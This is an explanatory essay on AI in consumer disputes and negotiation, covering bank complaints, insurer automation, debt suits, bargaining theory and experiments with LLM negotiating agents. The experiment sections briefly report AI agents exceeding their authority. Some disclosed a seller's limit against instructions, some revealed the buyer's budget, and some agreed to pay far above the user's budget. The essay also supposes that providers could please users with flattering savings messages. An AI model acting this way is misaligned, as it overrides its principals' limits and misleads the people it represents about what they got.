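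Companies granted some relief, in money or otherwise, in 49.3% of the cases that looked AI-written and 39.9% of those that looked human. People who use AI may differ from others in ways that also affect whether they get relief, so the researchers used differences between zip codes to separate the effect of AI from the effect of who uses it. AI use was more common where more households had internet access and where more residents spoke a language other than English at home. Before ChatGPT, neither of these predicted whether a company would grant relief. Using both, the researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points.

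This could be wrong if something else changed in those areas at the same time, so Shin and colleagues also ran three experiments in which 1,010 people played a company's complaint handler. In the first, participants read real complaints, some of which ChatGPT had edited to be clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. They rated how likely they were to offer money on a scale from 1 to 7, and their ratings were about 0.3 points higher for the edited complaints. People who had worked in finance reacted the same way. When the researchers matched the complaints for length, the gain fell to 0.17 points.

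So AI helped these customers partly by making them sound competent. Those who used it also seem to have been people who would otherwise have done worse than average, which is why Shin and colleagues call AI an "equalizer".

A bank's complaint handler is much easier to satisfy than a federal judge. The handler can refund a $30 fee without deciding whether the customer would win in court, and no opposing lawyer points out what the customer's letter omits. This may explain why better writing helped with the banks but didn't noticeably help in the lawsuits.

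It may not help with the banks for long, either. If a polished complaint does well because most complaints are messy, it will stand out less once everyone has an agent. The data end in early 2024, and the researchers couldn't see how companies adapted. Banks may also let AI read the complaints. In an experiment for *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), AI models were told to rate bank complaints on criteria such as the severity of the financial harm and how clearly the customer alleged an error. A system that reliably picked out the dates, the amounts and the mistake could treat a clumsy letter as well as a polished one, which would be fairer to people without agents and reduce the advantage of having one.

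### When insurers automate too

With health insurance, the number of people who appeal may matter more than how well they write their appeals. KFF, a health policy research group, found that insurers on the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov denied about a fifth of claims in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of the denials, and insurers reversed their decision in 44% of those appeals. That is at most about four reversals per 1,000 denials. Suppose AI agents made appealing so easy that patients contested 200 of every 1,000 denials. Even if the new appeals were weaker and only 20% succeeded, insurers would reverse 40 denials.

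Patients can already get AI-written appeal letters from start-ups such as Counterforce Health, but insurers automated first. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after an algorithm had flagged them. Cigna said that the system sped up payment for routine tests. An insurer that can reject claims this quickly could reject appeals at the same speed, and the patient's agent could write new ones just as fast. Somebody eventually has to look at the medical records. Many American patients can take a denial to an outside reviewer whose decision binds the insurer, and an agent that gets them that review may help them more than one that writes a better letter.

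Car insurers have had software for pricing injury claims since the 1990s. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* (Engstrom and Engstrom, 2023) describes Colossus, a program that most large American property and casualty insurers have used. The claims adjuster enters the injury, the treatment, the lost wages, whether fault is clear and the name of the claimant's lawyer. Colossus turns this into a score and then a recommended settlement range, and some insurers don't let adjusters go outside the range without a supervisor's approval. Insurers reportedly settle for about 20% less with Colossus than before. Critics allege that some insurers did this by leaving large past settlements out of the data.

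A 20% cut takes $4,000 from a claim that would once have settled for $20,000. The claimant's agent can look up jury verdicts and argue that the offer is low, but most settlements are confidential, so it can't easily show what the insurer paid other people with the same injury.

An insurer has also sued an AI provider over the help its system gave a claimant. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*, Dela Torre had already settled with the insurer Nippon when she went back to court with ChatGPT's help. Her filings included a garbled case citation. Nippon sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, for interfering with the settlement and practising law without a licence. Best Law Firms' *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure* reports that Nippon demanded $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI replied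 that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool. Whatever Nippon's motives, the suit closely resembles what Galanter called playing for rules. A win would give agent providers a reason to stop helping other claimants, which could be worth far more to insurers than the outcome of this case.

### Debt collection when lawsuits get cheaper

Debt collectors file so many suits that a small saving on each one matters a lot to them. American debt collection suits rose from less than 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, according to Pew Charitable Trusts figures cited by Engstrom and Engstrom. Their share of all civil cases rose from a ninth to about a quarter over the same period. Generative AI can't have caused this growth, but it could extend it.

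Suppose a collector spends $150 to prepare and file each suit and recovers the full debt in 40% of cases. Suing is worthwhile only if the debt exceeds $375, because 40% of $375 is $150. If AI cuts the cost to $80, the threshold drops to $200, and people who owe between $200 and $375 can now expect a lawsuit. Markovic (2026) warns of this kind of case in *Equal Justice & Generative AI*, where he says organisations will use AI against people in situations where hiring a lawyer is currently impractical.

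Debtors' agents could push the threshold back up. Collectors often win because the debtor never responds. Suppose every debtor had an agent that filed an answer, and the collector then had to spend another $100 proving the debt and recovered it only 20% of the time. Each suit would cost $180, so only debts above $900 would be worth suing over. AI agents could therefore lead to more debt suits or fewer, depending on how many debtors respond. Debtors would need to open the letter, or let an agent open it, and have a real defence. An agent can't do much for someone who plainly owes the money, except perhaps arrange a payment plan.

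Large companies can also use AI to choose which cases to fight. Engstrom and Engstrom describe software that Walmart developed with a law firm and a technology company for employment disputes and claims by customers who fall in its stores. The software reportedly drafts court papers and predicts how a case will end and what it will cost. If the predictions are good, a company can decide whom to settle with, like Ana, and whom to fight, like Ben, without guessing at their chances.

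It is unclear how much such tools have already tilted the courts. Engstrom and Engstrom note that plaintiffs won 70% of federal civil judgments in 1985 and have won 40% or less in recent decades. They list other possible causes of the decline, including new laws, less sympathetic juries and a different mix of cases.

### Equal access or two-tier justice?

In *Rebooting Justice* (2017), Benjamin Barton, a law professor, and Stephanos Bibas, now a federal judge, argued that the United States can't afford a lawyer for everyone with a civil dispute, and should instead make courts simple enough for people to manage alone with the help of technology. The unemployment trial and the bank complaints both support them. In the trial, 72% of the people without an offer of help from Harvard won. AI doesn't look helpful in the federal lawsuits, but federal courts are very different from the simple ones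 that Barton and Bibas wanted.

In *Access to A.I. Justice*, Simshaw (2022) worries that AI will leave the country with two tiers of legal help and considers three ways this could happen.

- **Human lawyers for the rich and inferior machines for everyone else.** The district court trial gives this some support, since help with forms was a poor substitute for a lawyer. But few people had a lawyer to begin with. Texas A&M University's *Without reforms, AI could deepen America's justice gap, expert says* (2026) cites an estimate that 92% of people with civil legal problems get no formal legal help. For most of them the alternative to a machine is nothing, though bad advice can still be worse than none.
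- **Powerful AI that only large firms and their clients can afford.** Colossus and the Walmart software fit this description. Their strength comes largely from private records of past cases, however, and cheap access to a good AI model doesn't give an individual those records.
- **Little change, with lawyers still out of reach for most people.** The jump in self-represented lawsuits counts against this if getting into court is the goal. If the goal is winning, the fear is harder to dismiss.

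Markovic is more worried about people who never ask for help. A tenant with a broken boiler may think she has a bad landlord and not realise she has a legal claim. AI would then mostly benefit people who already have the time and awareness to look into their rights. Cohen-Sasson's data partly support this. The share of self-represented plaintiffs whose court fees were waived because they couldn't afford them fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT, so the new plaintiffs were not mainly the poorest. But 79% of those with flagged complaints were suing for the first time in the data, compared with 70% of the others, so AI doesn't seem to be just a tool for habitual litigants. In the bank complaints, early AI use was highest in areas where many people spoke another language at home.

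Personal agents may weaken this objection, because they sometimes act without being asked. Muse found Bob Lindsey's cheaper shirts by reading his email, and a similar agent might find an unlawful fee or a court date. But it would have to recognise the legal problem, and people would have to trust it with their letters.

Markovic's prediction that landlords and debt collectors will sue more is the hardest to check, because evictions and debt suits mostly go to state courts, which Cohen-Sasson did not study. In the federal courts, the opposite seems to have happened. Self-represented plaintiffs filed 55% more cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release, while plaintiffs with lawyers filed 3% fewer. A much better test would compare how many eviction and debt suits were filed before and after 2022, and how many tenants and debtors responded.

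## How do bargaining position and information decide who gets the better price?

A good lawyer or AI system adds skill, but two equally skilled negotiators can still get very different deals because one may be able to wait longer, have a better alternative or know more about the other. Economists study these differences with models that leave skill out. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) assumed that both people were highly rational, "equal in bargaining skill" and fully informed about each other's preferences.

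### Outside options

Nash, a mathematician, set a few conditions for a reasonable deal. For example, no other deal should be better for both people, and if their positions are identical, they should gain equally. He proved that the only rule that meets all his conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two people's gains, each measured against having no deal.

In the internet renewal, the company would accept as little as $40 a month and the customer would pay up to $60. At a price of p dollars, the customer gains 60 − p and the company gains p − 40. Nash's rule picks the price that makes the product of these gains largest. The product is 2 × 18 = 36 at $58, 15 × 5 = 75 at $45, and reaches its maximum of 10 × 10 = 100 at $50. Nash's rule splits the surplus in half whenever both sides value each extra dollar equally.

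The split changes if one side is more worried about ending up with nothing. Suppose the company values every dollar equally, but the customer cares more about her first dollars of gain than about later ones, so that her satisfaction grows with the square root of her gain. The product of the company's gain and her satisfaction now peaks at a price of $53.33, which leaves her with a third of the surplus. Insurers have the same advantage over accident victims who can't afford to lose at trial.

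A rival offer should help the customer, but economists disagree about how much. One common approach is to measure her gain against the rival offer. If she can get an equally good plan elsewhere for $55, she will pay at most $55 here, and splitting the remaining $15 of surplus evenly gives a price of $47.50.

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains why a rival offer may not get a customer a better price. If she would get a price of $50 by continuing to bargain, she has no reason to leave for a plan that costs $55, and the company knows it. A rival offer lowers her price only if it beats what she would get anyway, in which case the company has to match it. Economists call this the outside option principle.

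| Best rival plan | Price if the rival plan sets her limit and they split the rest | Price under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| None below $60 | $50 | $50 |
| $55 | $47.50 | $50 |
| $45 | $42.50 | $45 |

*Monthly price, if both sides are equally patient and value each dollar equally.*

If the principle holds, an agent may save her nothing by finding a slightly cheaper rival, but it could save her a lot by finding a much cheaper one.

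The outside option principle depends on details of the procedure, such as who can walk away and when. In some of the negotiations in *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005), the person who made an offer could leave as soon as the other refused it. In theory, this made the other side's threat to delay nearly empty, and an experiment broadly confirmed that whoever made the first offer did much better. AI agents can end a conversation instantly, so their negotiations may resemble these more than haggling in a shop. Even with fixed rules, theory may not give a single price. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea studied a seller facing two buyers who value an item differently. If the buyers value it at $100 and $60, the principle gives a price of $60, but very patient bargainers could settle on any price from $50 to $100.

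### Patience

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of patience in 1982. The two sides take turns making offers until one accepts, and each round of waiting makes a deal worth less to them. Patience is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the share of a deal's value left after one round. If the customer's patience is 0.90, a gain of $10 in the next round is worth $9 to her now.

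Suppose the company makes the first offer. It has to give the customer just enough that she would not prefer to refuse and make her own offer in the next round. In that round, she would have to leave the company just enough to stop it from refusing. Call the company's patience d1 and the customer's d2. Solving both conditions together gives:

**Company's share of the surplus = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)**

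Handling a renewal is routine for the company, so suppose its patience is 0.99. The customer has other things to do, so suppose her patience is 0.90. The company's share of the $20 surplus is then 0.10 / 0.109, or about 92%. The customer gains about $1.65 and pays $58.35.

She accepts the company's offer of $1.65 because refusing would gain her nothing. If she refused and made the next offer, she could keep about $1.83, but waiting would take 10% of that and leave her with the same $1.65. Going first is therefore worth only about 18 cents to her, and her impatience costs her far more.

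If an AI agent waits for her and raises her patience to 0.98, the company's share falls to 0.02 / 0.0298, or about 67%. She gains about $6.58 and pays $53.42. In both cases, each side's share of the surplus is roughly inversely proportional to how much it loses by waiting. The agent reduces her loss per round from ten times the company's to twice the company's. If it made her as patient as the company, the price would be about $50.

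Finding a rival plan could help her more than waiting. At a patience of 0.90, even a $55 plan is cheaper than the $58.35 she would otherwise pay, so under the outside option principle the company has to lower its price to $55. An agent that bargained patiently and also found a $50 plan would get her a price of $50. Impatient customers gain most from an outside option because they would get little by continuing to bargain.

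The result can be much more extreme if each round costs a fixed amount instead of a percentage. A year's surplus on the renewal is $240. Suppose the company makes the first offer, and each round costs the customer $15 of her time and the company $5. According to Binmore and colleagues, the company then takes the entire $240. If an agent cuts the customer's cost to $1 a round, the company gets only $1 and she gets the other $239. But if the company also automates and cuts its cost to 50 cents, it gets everything again. Real negotiations are rarely this lopsided, but this version of the model shows that a cheap agent may not help much if the other side's is cheaper.

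Evidence from real bargaining supports the general idea. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, which found that more patient buyers paid less and that experienced people captured more of the surplus. But patient buyers may also have differed in other ways, such as wanting the item less, which could explain the lower prices.

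An agent can't remove every disadvantage of waiting. It can spend two hours on hold while the customer gets on with her day, but if she works from home and her internet connection stops on Friday, she still needs a deal by then. A tenant about to lose a flat or a claimant with rent to pay has the same problem.

### Private information

The example so far assumes that each side knows the other's limit. In practice, the customer doesn't know that the company would accept $40, and the company doesn't know that she would pay $60. If she reveals her limit and the company doesn't, it can claim that $57 is its lowest price, and she has no way to check. The company also starts with a better guess of her limit than she has of its limit, because it has seen how thousands of other customers responded to price rises. It may use her personal data to improve that guess.

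Both sides lose when they keep their limits secret, because some worthwhile deals fail. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives an example that fits the renewal well. Suppose each side thinks the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Both write down a price at the same time. If the customer's bid is at least as high as the company's asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

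Neither the company nor the customer should write down its true limit. A lower bid makes a deal less likely but gets the customer a better price if there is one, and a higher ask does the same for the company. In the most efficient equilibrium, the company asks for two-thirds of its limit plus $25, and the customer bids two-thirds of hers plus $8.33. If the company's limit is $40 and the customer's is $60, it asks for $51.67 and she bids $48.33. Her bid is below the company's ask, so they make no deal, although one would have been worth $20 a month to them combined.

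In this example, the two sides trade only when the surplus is at least $25, and they lose 16% of the possible gains. Better negotiating rules would not fix this. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if the two sides aren't sure a worthwhile deal exists, no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile deal gets made. Their result also applies to negotiations with many rounds of offers, so smarter agents would not remove the problem as long as each keeps its principal's limit secret.

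Many renewals avoid the losses from secrecy because both sides know that a deal makes sense. If the company will always accept $45 and customers will always pay $50, a fixed price of $47 works every time. Competition also helps. Ausubel and colleagues report that the losses quickly shrink towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

An agent can also reveal its principal's limit through its offers. A buyer that jumps from $45 to $55 after one refusal, for example, shows the seller a lot about what it can pay. Bergemann and colleagues had five AI models from 2025 bargain over products 15,000 times without knowing each other's limits. The most accommodating buyer, which conceded quickly, got the smallest share of the surplus and closed the fewest deals. The most successful model opened with ambitious offers and conceded gradually. The models differed in other ways too, so quick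 concessions may not have caused all of the gap.

### Reputation and final offers

Binmore and colleagues point out that the other side can dismiss a threat like "That's our final offer" as "mere bombast" unless carrying it out would be in the speaker's interest. Galanter noted that a repeat player's threats are easier to believe, and the renewal shows how this works with prices.

Suppose the company says that $58 is final, and the customer says she will leave unless she gets $50. If she means it, the company earns $10 a month above its limit by giving in and nothing by refusing. It should give in if she is its only customer, but it has 100,000 renewals a year. If giving in would lead just two other customers to hold out for the same $8 discount, the company would lose $16 a month on them to keep $10 from her. It would do better to refuse, and customers who understand this may not bother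 to ask.

Unlike the company, the customer has no other renewals to protect by holding firm. If the company refuses her a discount and the best rival plan costs $59, she would lose money by leaving, and the company knows that. She could tell her agent to cancel at any price above $50, but the company can't see that instruction, and any customer could claim to have given it. The company's firmness is easier to verify because thousands of people have already tried to get a discount and failed. It can also use an agent with no authority to go below $55, so sympathetic staff can't make exceptions.

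Reputation works less well if the company can make exceptions in private. It could give this customer her $50 price and hope nobody else hears about it, just as the phone company quietly paid Ana to avoid a ruling. Commitment can also backfire. If the company really can't go below $55 and her agent can't go above $50, they make no deal and lose the whole surplus.

### When the terms aren't negotiable

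Many companies don't bargain with individuals. A streaming service, for example, posts a price that the customer can only accept or decline, and waiting doesn't help because the company won't make a second offer. Osborne (2018) shows in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides on bargaining, that when one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and both sides know the size of the surplus, the side making the offer in theory takes all of it. The customer would then pay $60.

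A company that charges everyone the same price has to guess at many customers' limits. If it charges $52, a customer who would pay $60 still gains $8. She gains it because the company set one price for everyone, and her agent's bargaining skill makes no difference.

An agent facing a standard contract can only compare it with other offers, refuse it or leave. It might still help by noticing that a $45 plan rises to $65 after six months, or that its user doesn't need the service. But comparison can't help with a term that every seller uses, such as the arbitration clause in American brokerage contracts.

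If enough people have agents that compare offers, though, the standard price may fall. Suppose the company's limit is $40. 60% of its customers would pay $60 because they never look elsewhere, and the other 40% have found a rival at $50. Charging $60 earns an average of $12 per customer (60% of $20), and charging $50 earns $10, so the company charges $60 and loses the customers who compare. If agents raise the share who compare to 60%, charging $60 earns only $8, and the company does better at $50. Customers without an agent then pay less too. This assumes the company can't tell the two groups apart and charge them different prices.

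### Do AI agents use a strong position?

A good rival offer helps a customer little if her agent doesn't use it. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the sale of a house. The asking price was $240,000, the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Each of four small OpenAI models played both sides 100 times. People in an earlier experiment with the same house had typically settled at $230,000, the midpoint between the two limits. The models settled lower, between $225,000 and $228,500, and three of them often revealed the seller's limit early when playing the seller, against their instructions.

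The researchers then varied how strong each side's position was. The strong seller was in no hurry and had plenty of interest from buyers, while the weak one needed to sell in a recession. The strong buyer was an investor with several alternatives, while the weak one lived in an apartment with young children and had found no other house.

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
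|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $232,500 | $230,000 | $233,800 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $233,800 |

*Median price when the models also had a description of the house and nearby sales. The other side's position was neutral.*

Two of the models settled at the same price regardless of bargaining position. With o4-mini, the desperate seller got almost $9,000 more than the one who could wait. Only GPT-4.1-mini showed any sign of the expected pattern, and only for buyers.

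This evidence is weaker than it looks. The buyers' instructions gave a target price of $225,000, so a buyer that opened there and stuck to it may have been following instructions. The researchers had no human results for the strong and weak positions, so they couldn't show that people would have done better. Their conclusion that better models don't negotiate better also rests on only four small models from one company.

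Newer and larger models did respond to their bargaining position in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over how much stock to order and what to pay for it. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low, but both agents knew how patient each side was. Liang and Xu could therefore compare each result with what fully rational bargainers would do.

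The more patient side generally did better, but by much less than theory predicts. When the seller's patience was 0.9 and the buyer's was 0.4, the buyer's predicted share of the surplus was about 13%, but the buyer got 40.2%. With those numbers reversed, the predicted share was about 91%, but the buyer got 70.9%. All nine models reached splits closer to half than predicted.

The factors the researchers varied explained only about 15% of the total variation in the split, so an individual result could still differ a lot from the average. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation.

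The agents also took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in theory. By the study's measure of patience, the delay caused a large loss, but a round between AI agents lasts seconds, so the delay may barely affect a customer unless a person has to approve each offer.

People can now choose how patiently their agent bargains, so a customer who needs a deal by Friday can tell her agent to act as if she had all month. Liang and Xu tested this by giving agents a patience figure that differed from their principal's real one. When the real figure was 0.7, sellers using seven of the nine models did best if their agent acted as though it were 0.9. Results for buyers were mixed, and some did better when their agent acted less patient than they were.

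These tests, however, gave the other agent the invented figure as a fact. A real company has no reason to believe a customer's agent that says it can wait forever, especially if the company can see when the customer's contract ends. The study also gave neither side an outside option, so it can't show how well agents use a rival offer, which may be a customer's best source of bargaining power.

If agents keep splitting deals more evenly than theory predicts, the customer in the renewal would benefit, since her theoretical share without an agent is only 8%. But companies may switch to agents that follow the theory more closely. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes an agent that calculates Rubinstein's share with ordinary code and uses a language model only to write the messages. A customer's agent could run the same calculation,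 but the calculation requires an estimate of the other side's patience, and the company can base its estimate on thousands of past renewals.

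## Does the side with the stronger AI model get the better deal?

When agents that run on different models bargain, the side with the stronger model usually gets the better price. In the experiments so far, the gap ranges from about 1% to 14% of the price, or 50 cents to $7 a month on a $50 internet contract. But most of these experiments pitted otherwise equal sides against each other, so they leave out much of what makes a company a repeat player.

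### Simulated customers and shops

*The Automated but Risky Game* contains the test that most resembles a customer facing a shop. Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had AI agents haggle over real cars, electronics and homes. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and only the buyer's agent knew its user's budget. Each of nine models played both roles against every model, including itself, across 50 products with five budgets per product, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations.

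To measure the financial effect of the capability gap, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators in the test, as the strong model. They then replaced it with a weaker model on one side at a time.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount | Price of a $1,000 item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | $939 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | $970 |
| Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | $969 |
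| Qwen-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | $949 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | $827 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen-7B | 13.1% | $869 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen-14B | 11.3% | $887 |

*Discounts from the retail price in Zhu and colleagues. The last column applies them to a made-up product.*

Buyers with the weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than buyers with DeepSeek-R1. Sellers with the weaker models got 7% to 14% less.

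That 14% is the fall in the average price, though the study and Stanford HAI's summary of the research, *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), both describe it as lost profit. Profit would fall much further. Suppose the $1,000 item costs the seller $800. Two strong agents settle at $939, leaving a profit of $139. With GPT-3.5 selling, the price is $827 and the profit is $27, about 80% less.

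These percentages are rough. They come from the 39 cases in which all seven pairings reached a deal, so they leave out any cases where a weak agent failed to reach one. The average deal was worth about $1.4 million, so a few expensive homes probably account for most of the dollars.

The seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the best and worst buyer models got discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart, compared with a difference of up to 14.9 points between seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. This may be because both agents could see the retail price, so the buyer had to argue for a lower price while the seller could refuse to move from it.

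If that pattern holds outside the simulation, it favours companies, because they are usually the sellers. On the $1,000 item, a customer who upgrades from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1 against a strong seller saves $31. A shop that makes the same upgrade against a strong buyer gains $112 on each sale. Customers do best when the company's agent is weak, but the company has a strong incentive to replace a weak agent.

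A stronger model isn't better at everything, though. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller but closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 earned more in total as a seller because it balanced price against the risk of losing the sale. A company can spread that risk over thousands of customers, unlike someone with one contract to renew.

Weaker models also made costly mistakes. Qwen-7B went over its user's budget in almost 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6%, compared with less than 3% for most of the others. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent agreed to pay $900. Some agents told the seller the buyer's budget and then agreed to pay more than the retail price.

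Even good agents bargained less hard when they had more to spend. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points lower at the most generous budgets than at the tightest, because agents tended to accept the first price that fit the budget. The internet customer might therefore do better by telling her agent that her limit is $50, not $60, as long as she is willing to step in if the talks fail. An agent that can see a large bank balance may accept a price too soon even if she tells it nothing about her budget.

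### An office market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the capability gap with real people trading their own belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each got $100 to spend and talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's Slack without checking back with anyone.

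Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every employee's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees didn't know about this difference. They later exchanged goods based on the 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, that agents had made in one of the all-Opus markets.

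People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. The same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was selling and $2.45 less when Opus was buying. If the models were equally good, chance would produce gaps that large only about 3% and 1.5% of the time. In one case, a seller sold a broken folding bike for $65 with Opus and sold it to the same buyer for $38 with Haiku.

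Relative to the mean price of $20.05, Opus was worth about 13% to a seller and 12% to a buyer. The mean is a better comparison than the median price of $12, of which $2.68 is more than a fifth, because expensive items probably account for much of the average gap.

Random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of people who chose their own agents. Its weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that prices exist only for completed deals, and Opus may have found better trading partners as well as bargained better with them. For example, Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after several agents bid up its $60 asking price. Haiku asked for $40 and settled for $35.

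Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but this comparison probably exaggerates the effect of having a stronger model. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic found when it compared the same items, so the two groups of deals probably involved different goods.

In *Project Deal*, buyers and sellers gained about equally from the stronger model, unlike in Zhu and colleagues' simulation. Second-hand goods have no official retail price, so both agents could argue over what a used bike was worth. An internet contract does have a list price, so the simulation may be a better guide to who gains from an upgrade there, even though *Project Deal* is more realistic in other ways.

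Suppose a stronger model would save the internet customer 12% of her $50 monthly price, which is $6 a month or $72 a year. If she can rent the model for one negotiation for an extra $2, doing so is worth it. If it comes only with a subscription that costs $20 a month more, the renewal alone doesn't justify it. The company has 100,000 renewals, so a similar gain on each would be worth $7.2 million a year. The company would therefore pay for the better model under either pricing plan.

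Most of the benefit cancels out when both sides upgrade. The *Project Deal* estimates imply that moving both agents from Haiku to Opus would raise the price by 23 cents. Each side would still have a reason to pay for Opus, because it would lose more than $2 if only the other side upgraded.

### Did the people with weaker agents notice?

Anthropic wrote that people with Haiku got worse deals but "didn't seem to notice it". Some press coverage stated this more firmly, such as The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, whose headline adds that the losers don't even notice. The survey behind this claim can't settle whether they noticed.

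Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06, both almost exactly at the midpoint. But a deal can seem fair without being the best one available. Someone who pays a colleague $14 for a lamp can reasonably call that fair, even if a better agent would have got it for $12.

The more useful measure is how people ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 ranked the Haiku result higher. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

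They may still have had a preference. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to favour the same model for the result to be statistically significant. If 70% of people in general would prefer what Opus got, a sample of 28 would reach 20 only about half the time. The actual result, 61%, is compatible with a true figure from roughly 40% to 80%.

The ranking also reflected both price and taste. An employee might prefer the Haiku market because Haiku happened to find her a book she had wanted for years, even if she knew it had paid $3 too much.

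A better reason to think customers won't notice a weak agent is that they have nothing to compare it with. These employees could compare four sets of results for the same goods, but the internet customer sees only the price her own agent got. If it brings the bill down from $60 to $55, she will probably be pleased, even if a better agent would have got it down to $48. An agent provider could then keep her happy with a friendly manner and a message about how much she saved, without spending anything on improving its agent's negotiating.

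### What an agent doesn't know about its user

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded on their behalf to get them a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agent had understood their taste.

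The agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and perhaps it is, but the agent still got about 18 of the 45 pairs wrong.

The agents did well once trading began, but the market fell short of the best possible result, mostly because the agents didn't know enough about their users. An agent doesn't help its user much by bargaining hard for the wrong book. Similarly, in *Project Deal*, an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

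Companies can tell their agents what they want more easily than customers can. An internet company can do it with a few numbers, such as the profit on each plan and the cost of losing a customer. A customer may care about upload speed because she works from home, and about a short contract because she might move in the spring, but not think to mention either. A stronger model could still get her a low price on the wrong plan. A personal agent that has read her email for a year would have far more information about her than one that has chatted with her for five minutes.

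Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. However, a book swap among colleagues is an undemanding test of bargaining, because little was at stake and the aim was for everyone to get a good book to read.

### How much do instructions matter?

If instructions made a big difference, a customer with a weaker agent could make up for it by telling the agent how to bargain. In *Project Deal*, some people asked their agents to go easy because they were dealing with colleagues, while another told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared their results with everyone else's.

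Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also started by asking for about $26 more. After Anthropic accounted for that, only about $1 of the difference remained, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers paid slightly more than others, which could also be chance. The agents did follow their users' instructions. One man asked his to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout the market.

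This is weak evidence that instructions don't matter. Anthropic didn't assign the instructions at random, and the results were imprecise. Items from aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, and items offered by Opus were 6.6 points more likely to sell than those offered by Haiku. The two differences were similar in size, and neither was statistically significant. An asking price is also an instruction, so some aggressive sellers may have earned more because they told their agents to start high, although they may simply have had better things to sell.

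Anthropic notes that its result is somewhat at odds with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's demographics and prompting both affected how their agents performed. If their finding is right, people who are good at explaining what they want would keep an advantage even when everyone uses the same model.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, tested prompts more directly through an open competition. People from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then played each other in a round-robin tournament of over 180,000 negotiations. The scenarios ranged from simple sales to contracts with several terms to settle, including job offers and leases. According to MIT Sloan, where the study began, the design drew on Robert Axelrod's tournaments around 1980, in which people submitted strategies for the prisoner's dilemma.

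The prompts clearly mattered. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that agents with a warmer manner got better results. Other instructions in their prompts may explain more of this than warmth does, since someone who thinks to ask for warmth may also give better advice on tactics. But it makes sense that warmth would help in negotiating a lease. If the tenant most wants to move in early and the landlord most wants a two-year tenancy, a friendly exchange of questions may uncover a deal that suits both. Warmth helps less when the only question is whether the rent is $1,400 or $1,500.

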